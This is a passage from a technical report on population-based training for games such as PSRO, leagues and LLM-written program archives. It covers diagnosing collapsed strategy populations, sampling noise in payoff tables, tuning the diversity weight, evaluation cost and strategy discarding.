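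This result is stronger evidence of variety in code than of variety in play. The map used the same kind of code embedding that the archive had used to judge novelty, so the method was partly optimizing the measure used to evaluate it. Two programs with very different code could also follow the same route. In a tournament of the best programs, the differences were not statistically reliable, and the strongest evader came from the method that improved a single strategy. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the language model already knew good pursuit programs from textbooks and public code, which would make the search seem less necessary than it might be in an unfamiliar game.

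### PSRO with programs instead of networks

A language model can also write the responses in PSRO. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) give the model the rules of the game and either the current opponents' code or a description of that code. The model writes a program as its response, and in some versions of the method they test the program and ask the model to improve it. The method has no novelty test, so variety has to come from the opponents in the prompt.

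The researchers played matches of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past competitions. The table shows the average score per match and the loss against the worst opponent:

| Method | Average score | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ten revisions, with opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| One attempt, with descriptions of opponents | 130.2 | 66.7 |
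| One attempt, with no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 |

Giving the model information about opponents made little difference to the average score but reduced the worst loss from 614 to 67. Showing it the five most heavily weighted opponents generally worked better than showing only those above a minimum weight. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest strategy, so a minimum weight may leave only one opponent in the prompt and lead to a counter-strategy tailored to that opponent.

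The evolutionary search had the smallest worst loss, but its uncertainty of about 20 points is larger than its lead over the version with revisions. The neural-network baseline is also weak, since random play would have averaged about zero. In 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, the evolutionary search was compared with a stronger baseline, a player that used a near-exact equilibrium in every hand. Against a test group of three opponents, the evolved programs won 49.3 on average and the equilibrium player won 39.8. The programs lost only 4.4 to the equilibrium player and won much more from an opponent that always called. They could do this because they tracked the opponent's habits from hand to hand.

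### Whether separate runs find the same strategies

Repeating the training and combining the results adds variety only if separate runs find different strategies. Liu, Lanctot and colleagues trained two populations independently in running-with-scissors, from the same starting strategy, and compared how their members chose actions. Both populations discovered, in the same order, the three strategies that collect a single resource. They then diverged, because small differences in one response changed what the next response had to beat.

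The Core War experiment is much larger, with 96 runs that each began from a different human warrior. Kumar and colleagues tested the winners against the 317 human warriors and found that their scores became more alike over the rounds, but their code did not. The runs seemed to produce differently written programs that performed similarly.

Kumar and colleagues call this convergence in behaviour, but they measured it from results, so this report calls it a loss of response diversity. Rising strength alone could explain some of it. If every warrior beat every human opponent by the maximum score, their results would be identical even if they won in completely different ways. The trend was also weak. It appeared only across many runs, and on the fitted curve full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The two experiments suggest that repeated runs are more useful for finding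 variations on advanced strategies than for finding new basic ones, and that different code is poor evidence of different results.

### Choosing a method

A league suits a developer who wants one robust player and has enough compute to train opponents that nobody will use afterwards. If human games or varied fixed opponents are available, starting with them takes less compute than training a full set of exploiters. Exploiters become more valuable once the main agent has stopped losing to those opponents.

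A shared network is more attractive when every strategy needs the same difficult skills, such as controlling a body or remembering what an opponent has done, or when a player must adapt during a match. It is a poor choice when old strategies must stay exactly as they were, unless the developer saves separate copies of the network.

Building an archive of programs requires a fast simulator, because most candidates are tested and then discarded. But a person can read the winning strategy to see what it does. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether their approach can handle games like StarCraft, where a program would have to process far more information. There, a language model could perhaps write the high-level plan while neural networks carry it out.

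The 2025 drone volleyball experiment by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues supports that kind of division. They separated team tactics from flying skills such as serving, passing and attacking. Their method won an average of 82.9 percent of its matches against five baselines: self-play, fictitious self-play, two versions of PSRO, and hand-written rules that used the same kind of division. It won 71 percent against the hand-written rules, which were the strongest baseline, and an average of about 86 percent against the four learned ones.

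These results do not show whether self-play or PSRO works better in this game. The winning method trained its tactics against an equilibrium mixture of earlier strategies, as one of the PSRO baselines did. It differed mainly in training flying skills separately, and no method for choosing opponents made up for the lack of that training. A comparison of self-play and PSRO would need to give both the same flying skills and change only the opponents that the tactics train against.

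## Recognising and repairing a collapsed population

A league, shared network or archive may stop producing useful strategies for any of four reasons. One strategy may be better than all the others, or training may keep producing copies of existing strategies. The population may be stuck in a cycle that leaves out better strategies. Or its apparent variety may come from noise or from strategies that lose on purpose. A dominant strategy needs no repair, but each of the other three causes needs a different repair.

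In RPS-X, X beats rock, paper and scissors by 0.4 each. If we add a player who always resigns, the game gives an example of each case. We calculate the scores below from each population's results against itself.

| Population | Payoff table | Equilibrium | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors, X | X never loses | X always | 0 | 2.15 | 0 |
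| Three copies of paper | All zeros | Any mixture | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each wins once and loses once | One third each | 1/3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, resigner | The same, plus a row of losses | One third each of the first three | 1/3 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Diversity scores alone aren't enough to diagnose a collapse. The strongest and weakest populations here both have an effective diversity of zero, and the population with the resigner has the highest expected cardinality.

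Exploitability is more informative, but in a large game a developer has to estimate it by training an opponent. A training method that keeps producing copies may produce another copy as the test opponent. That copy would only tie, so in rock-paper-scissors a population of three copies of paper would appear to have an exploitability of 0 instead of 1. It is safer to train the test opponent from different starting weights, with a different algorithm or for much longer.

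### A strategy that really is the best

Exploitability distinguishes a collapsed population from one that contains a truly best strategy. A truly best strategy never loses in the payoff table and takes all the equilibrium weight, and exploitability falls to zero and stays there. In a population of only rock and paper, paper also never loses and takes all the weight, and effective diversity is zero, but exploitability is 1 because the missing strategy, scissors, beats paper.

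The table cannot show whether a new strategy would beat the dominant one, so the developer has to train new responses to the dominant strategy from several starting points. Over 1,000 matches, a response has to win about 53 percent to be two standard errors above an even result. One of ten responses may reach that by luck, so the best one should play a fresh set of matches. If none beats the dominant strategy, the population needs no repair for the purpose of finding an equilibrium.

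### Repeated copies

Copies have nearly identical rows in the payoff matrix and tie with each other. Exploitability and effective diversity stay flat as the population grows. Expected cardinality may still rise slowly, because each copy adds a little to it.

Sampling noise keeps the rows of identical strategies from matching exactly. In a table of 40 strategies with 1,000 matches per pair, the rows of two copies are typically about 0.14 apart. If the 40 strategies are evenly spaced around a disc and the largest payoff is 0.5, the true distance between neighbours is 0.35, so a developer can distinguish them from copies. With only 100 matches per pair, copies are about 0.44 apart, which is more than the true distance between neighbours.

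Equilibrium weights can also help identify copies. With exact payoffs, two copies of scissors can share their third of the weight. But Zhang and colleagues point out that symmetric zero-sum games without special coincidences, such as exact ties, have only equilibria that use an odd number of strategies. Noise in the measured payoffs removes the exact ties, so one scissors usually gets the whole third and the other gets nothing. If replaying the matches moves the weight from one to the other, they are probably copies.

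Changing the random seed is a weak remedy. *PopGen* (2026) trained groups of four strategies by self-play in a cooperative game where players meet at one of four landmarks. Each group covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one of the five groups all four strategies chose the same landmark. Four independent random choices would cover 2.7 on average, so training from separate seeds spread the strategies out no better than chance. Adding earlier versions of the same strategies didn't help either, because they differed from the later ones only in skill.

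A better remedy is to change the mixture of opponents enough to change the best response. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a mixture has only one best response, all sufficiently similar mixtures have the same one. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to any mixture of rock and paper with more than one third rock. Reducing rock from 50 to 40 percent would therefore produce paper again, while reducing it to 30 percent would produce scissors.

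The problem may also be in the training program. The optimiser keeps information from earlier updates, and many published programs carry that information over from one strategy to the next. *Simulation-Free PSRO* found that resetting the optimiser before training each new strategy generally improved results.

### A cycle that leaves out better strategies

When a population is stuck in a cycle, its exploitability stops falling, as it does at 0.4 for rock, paper and scissors in RPS-X. The population otherwise looks healthy, because its members beat one another in a circle, several share the equilibrium weight, and the diversity scores are well above zero. One round without improvement is not enough evidence of a cycle, because plain PSRO also spends one round at 0.4 before it finds X.

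The rule that chooses the opponents can cause this problem even when every best response is exact. Muller and colleagues give an example in which α-Rank supplies the mixture. Four strategies, A to D, beat one another in cycles by margins of various sizes, and X beats them all by a small margin. With a margin of 0.1 for X and 2 for their parameter $\phi$, the candidates score as follows once the population contains A to D:

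| Candidate | Weight in the mixture | Average score against the mixture | Share of the mixture it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | −0.17 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.17 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.67 | 1/3 |
| D | 1/6 | −0.67 | 1/6 |
| X | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |

C has the highest average score because it beats B by 4, so training returns C again and never finds X. Muller and colleagues fix this by choosing the candidate that beats the largest share of the mixture, which here is X.

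Training against the Nash equilibrium of the table would also find X. No known strategy can score above zero against that equilibrium, so X, which scores 0.1, is the best response. A good general test is to train a response to the table's equilibrium, with no diversity bonus and no filter on the opponents. If the response scores above zero, the population was missing a strategy that beats the equilibrium.

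A new response that only ties with the population's equilibrium may still be worth adding, provided it isn't a copy of a strategy already in the population. McAleer and colleagues prove that if a population lacks some of the strategies in an equilibrium of the full game, at least one of the missing strategies ties with or beats the population's own equilibrium.

### Deliberate losing

A strategy that loses on purpose has a row of mostly negative payoffs and no equilibrium weight. Adding it to the population can raise expected cardinality and the distance from the gamescape without changing effective diversity or exploitability.

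The simplest test of a new strategy trained with a diversity bonus is its average score against the population's equilibrium. In a symmetric game, a copy of any equilibrium strategy scores zero, so a new strategy that scores clearly below zero has given up points for its bonus. The developer can then continue training it without the bonus. If its score quickly rises to zero or above, the bonus was causing the losses. A small loss may be acceptable if the strategy is a step towards a stronger one, but it should lead to lower exploitability within a few rounds.

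### How noise imitates diversity

Payoff tables are estimates, but the survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) points out that many methods treat them as exact. With 1,000 matches, a win rate near one half has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/1000}\approx0.016$.

Suppose 40 strategies are evenly spaced around a disc, and each payoff is the win rate minus one half, so the largest is 0.5. The exact table has rank 2, and both of its nonzero singular values are 10. The singular values of an antisymmetric table are the sizes $\omega$ of its discs, each counted twice. If every payoff has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the errors add singular values of up to about $2\sigma\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of strategies. The table almost always has full rank, 40, however small these errors are.

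| Matches per pair | Standard error | Largest singular value from noise | Expected cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 5.0 |

These figures assume the same error in every pairing. Lopsided pairings have smaller errors, which would reduce the 2.3 to about 2.2.

Noise matters more as the population grows. With 80 strategies on the same disc and 1,000 matches per pair, expected cardinality would be about 3.4 instead of 2.3, although the game has no new dimension. Measured diversity can therefore rise only because the table is larger. Forty copies of one strategy, with 100 matches per pair, would score about 3.3 when the correct score is zero. Effective diversity is less sensitive to noise and would be roughly 0.02 for the same table.

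To exclude noise, a developer can count only the singular values clearly above $2\sigma\sqrt n$. In the example with 1,000 matches, only the two values near 10 meet this test. The developer can also play a second set of matches and check whether the strategies have similar positions in each disc, allowing for rotation.

Errors in the estimated payoffs also affect the equilibrium. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) uses the guarantee that if every payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, no player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching from the estimated equilibrium to another strategy in the table. In a table of 40 strategies, the largest error among the 780 pairs is likely to be about 0.05 after 1,000 matches per pair, so the guarantee only limits the gain to 0.1, or ten percentage points in win rate. The actual gain is usually much smaller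 because errors partly cancel, but a player could still gain more by switching to a strategy outside the table.

### Setting the diversity weight

Yao and colleagues varied the diversity weight of PSD-PSRO in two games. The table gives the final exploitability.

| Diversity weight | Seven-hump game | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.409 | 0.590 |
| 0.1 | – | 0.403 |
| 0.5 | – | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.398 |
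| 2 | 0.017 | 0.412 |
| 3 | 0.029 | – |
| 5 | 0.037 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 0.043 | – |
| 50 | 0.082 | – |

A bonus weight of 5 works well in the seven-hump game but is worse than no bonus in Leduc poker, so a weight that works in one game may not suit another. But in both games a wide range of weights improves on no bonus, so a coarse search is enough to start with.

The search for a diversity weight should include zero, because in the nine-hump game none of the weights Liu and colleagues tried gave lower exploitability than no bonus, and very large weights made it much higher. The useful range can also be narrow. In simulated football, their method won 61 percent of its matches against plain PSRO with a response weight of 0.5, but only 48 percent with 0.2 and 49 percent with 1.0.

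A reasonable starting weight makes the bonus about as large as the gain from a typical improvement. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, a new move was 4.2 from the policy hull, so a weight of 0.1 would add 0.42, about as much as X gains by winning. The developer can then try weights ten times larger and smaller, and refine the search around the best. The developer should compare weights by exploitability, measured over several runs with a separately trained opponent, because a larger weight is likely to improve the diversity score whether or not it reduces exploitability.

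It is less clear whether the weight should change during training. In the nine-hump game, Liu and colleagues reduced both weights to 30 percent of their initial values over 50 rounds. Perez-Nieves and colleagues instead raised the weight in the seven-hump game, which also worked. In either case, a few final rounds without the bonus would show whether an ordinary best response can still improve the population.

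### Why winning comes first

Liu and colleagues add the response bonus only after training a strategy to win. Their lower bound for the complete rock-paper-scissors triangle illustrates the reason:

| Result against each of the three opponents | Bonus |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 3.00 |
| −0.9 | 2.43 |
| −0.8 | 1.92 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 |

An untrained strategy that scores −0.9 against everyone gets a larger bonus by losing more. To earn a bonus for winning, it would first have to pass through zero, where the bonus disappears. Once a strategy has learned to score 0.1, the same bonus rewards further wins. Yao and colleagues suspect that the danger of deliberate losing explains the order.

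Training for wins first protects a learner only if the learner moves in small steps. For games with a complete payoff table, Liu and colleagues' program chooses the known strategy with the largest diversity bonus, regardless of its results, and moves the new strategy towards it. In the experiment with the AlphaStar table, the program made this move with 20 percent probability and moved the strategy halfway. If the known strategy always resigned, training for wins first would not prevent the move. In the nine-hump game, the program optimises winning and both bonuses together. The ablations vary the weights but not the order, so the argument for training for wins first relies on arithmetic, not on experiments. Rejecting any new strategy that scores far below zero against the equilibrium is a simple extra safeguard.

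### The cost of evaluation

If each of $N$ players has $M$ strategies, including one new one each, the new strategies create $M^N-(M-1)^N$ combinations to evaluate. *Simulation-Free PSRO* gives an example with four players, ten strategies each and 1,000 matches per combination:

| Players | Strategies each | New combinations | Matches at 1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 19 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 199 | 199,000 |
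| 4 | 10 | 3,439 | 3,439,000 |

The paper estimates that training one response takes only about 10,000 matches, and concludes that evaluation is the most computationally demanding part of PSRO. Its four-player example overstates how much evaluation two-player games need, since the same settings require 19,000 matches with two players. Its experiments also used at least 20,000 matches to train each response. In Yao and colleagues' timings for Leduc poker, evaluation took only about half as long as training. Evaluation takes a larger share of the time as the population grows, so a developer should time both before deciding which to reduce.

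Concentrating matches on the pairs whose results matter most can reduce the total number needed. *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* (2021) maintains a probability distribution over the unknown payoffs and repeatedly samples the payoff expected to reveal the most about the ranking, instead of giving every pair the same number of matches.

*Simulation-Free PSRO* removes the separate evaluation matches and reuses results from training. While a new strategy trains, the program records its average result against each opponent. By the end of training, these averages are out of date. If a strategy's win rate against an opponent rises steadily from 20 to 80 percent, the recorded average is 50 percent, and a strong counter looks only evenly matched. The paper therefore uses this rough table of averages only to decide which strategy to discard.

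### Which strategies to discard

The method keeps a fixed number of strategies, called a window. The experiments used a window of 30. When the window is full, each new strategy leads to one removal:

1. Add the new strategy's training results to the rough payoff table.
2. Apply Nash clustering, which sorts the strategies into layers of strength.
3. In the weakest layer, remove the strategy with the smallest equilibrium weight.

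This is safer than removing the strategy with the lowest average. In the earlier league of two papers, one rock and one scissors, that would remove the only rock. With exact payoffs, the rule removes a paper instead, because all four strategies are in one layer and each paper has a weight of one sixth.

Over five runs per game, the method had slightly lower exploitability than PSD-PSRO in Leduc poker and the lowest of any method tested in two-player Goofspiel. Plain PSRO took 2.58 times as long as the method in Leduc poker, 1.81 times in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times in three-player Goofspiel. Removing strategies at random or leaving the window unlimited made results in Leduc poker significantly worse. A window of 5 was also much worse than one of 30.

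In Leduc poker, the researchers combined the window with PSD-PSRO's diversity bonus. In Goofspiel, they combined it with Anytime PSRO's rule for choosing opponents. They left out the other component in each game because adding it didn't help. A developer with a new game would have to compare these versions too.

The experiments also measured every method's exploitability at a Nash equilibrium of its strategies. A simulation-free method cannot calculate that equilibrium accurately from its rough table, so a developer would need to evaluate the final window properly once before using the population. At 1,000 matches per pair, this takes 900,000 matches for two players with 30 strategies each, compared with 10 million for a complete table of 100 strategies each.

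### When a discarded strategy is needed again

Discarding strategies can bring back the cycles that populations were meant to prevent. *Simulation-Free PSRO* includes a proof that PSRO still converges if it removes only strategies with zero equilibrium weight. Rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample:

| Population before training | New strategy | Equilibrium | Population after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
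| Rock | Paper | Paper always | Paper |
| Paper | Scissors | Scissors always | Scissors |
| Scissors | Rock | Rock always | Rock |

The proof relies on the sum of all players' payoffs increasing until training stops. In a zero-sum game that sum is always zero, so the proof does not rule out a loop. A strategy with no weight in the current equilibrium may be needed once the equilibrium changes.

The practical method avoids this loop if its window holds at least three strategies. In general, the window must hold at least as many strategies as an equilibrium needs, and it may have to be larger while training passes through the widest part of a game's spinning top. Sanjaya and colleagues needed populations of about 50 in chess, which suggests that a window of 30 may be too small for some games.

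Storing a strategy usually takes far fewer resources than training one, so a developer can save discarded strategies and occasionally play them against the current equilibrium. Testing 70 old strategies for 1,000 matches each takes 70,000 matches. If one wins by more than noise could explain, the developer can return it to the population without retraining it.

### A checklist

1. Estimate the sampling error, and replay enough matches to see which differences between strategies persist.
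2. Train several responses to the table's Nash equilibrium without a diversity bonus, from different starting points.
3. If a response wins in fresh matches, add it and repeat step 2. If none does after thorough training, the population needs no repair for the purpose of finding an equilibrium.
4. Look for strategies with matching rows, and test them against opponents from outside the table before treating them as copies.
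5. If training keeps producing copies, reset the optimiser and train against very different mixtures.
6. If new strategies score below zero against the equilibrium, reduce the diversity weight or train for winning first.
7. Compare several diversity weights, including zero, by their effect on exploitability.
8. Discard strategies only when evaluation costs too much, and keep them on disk for later tests.
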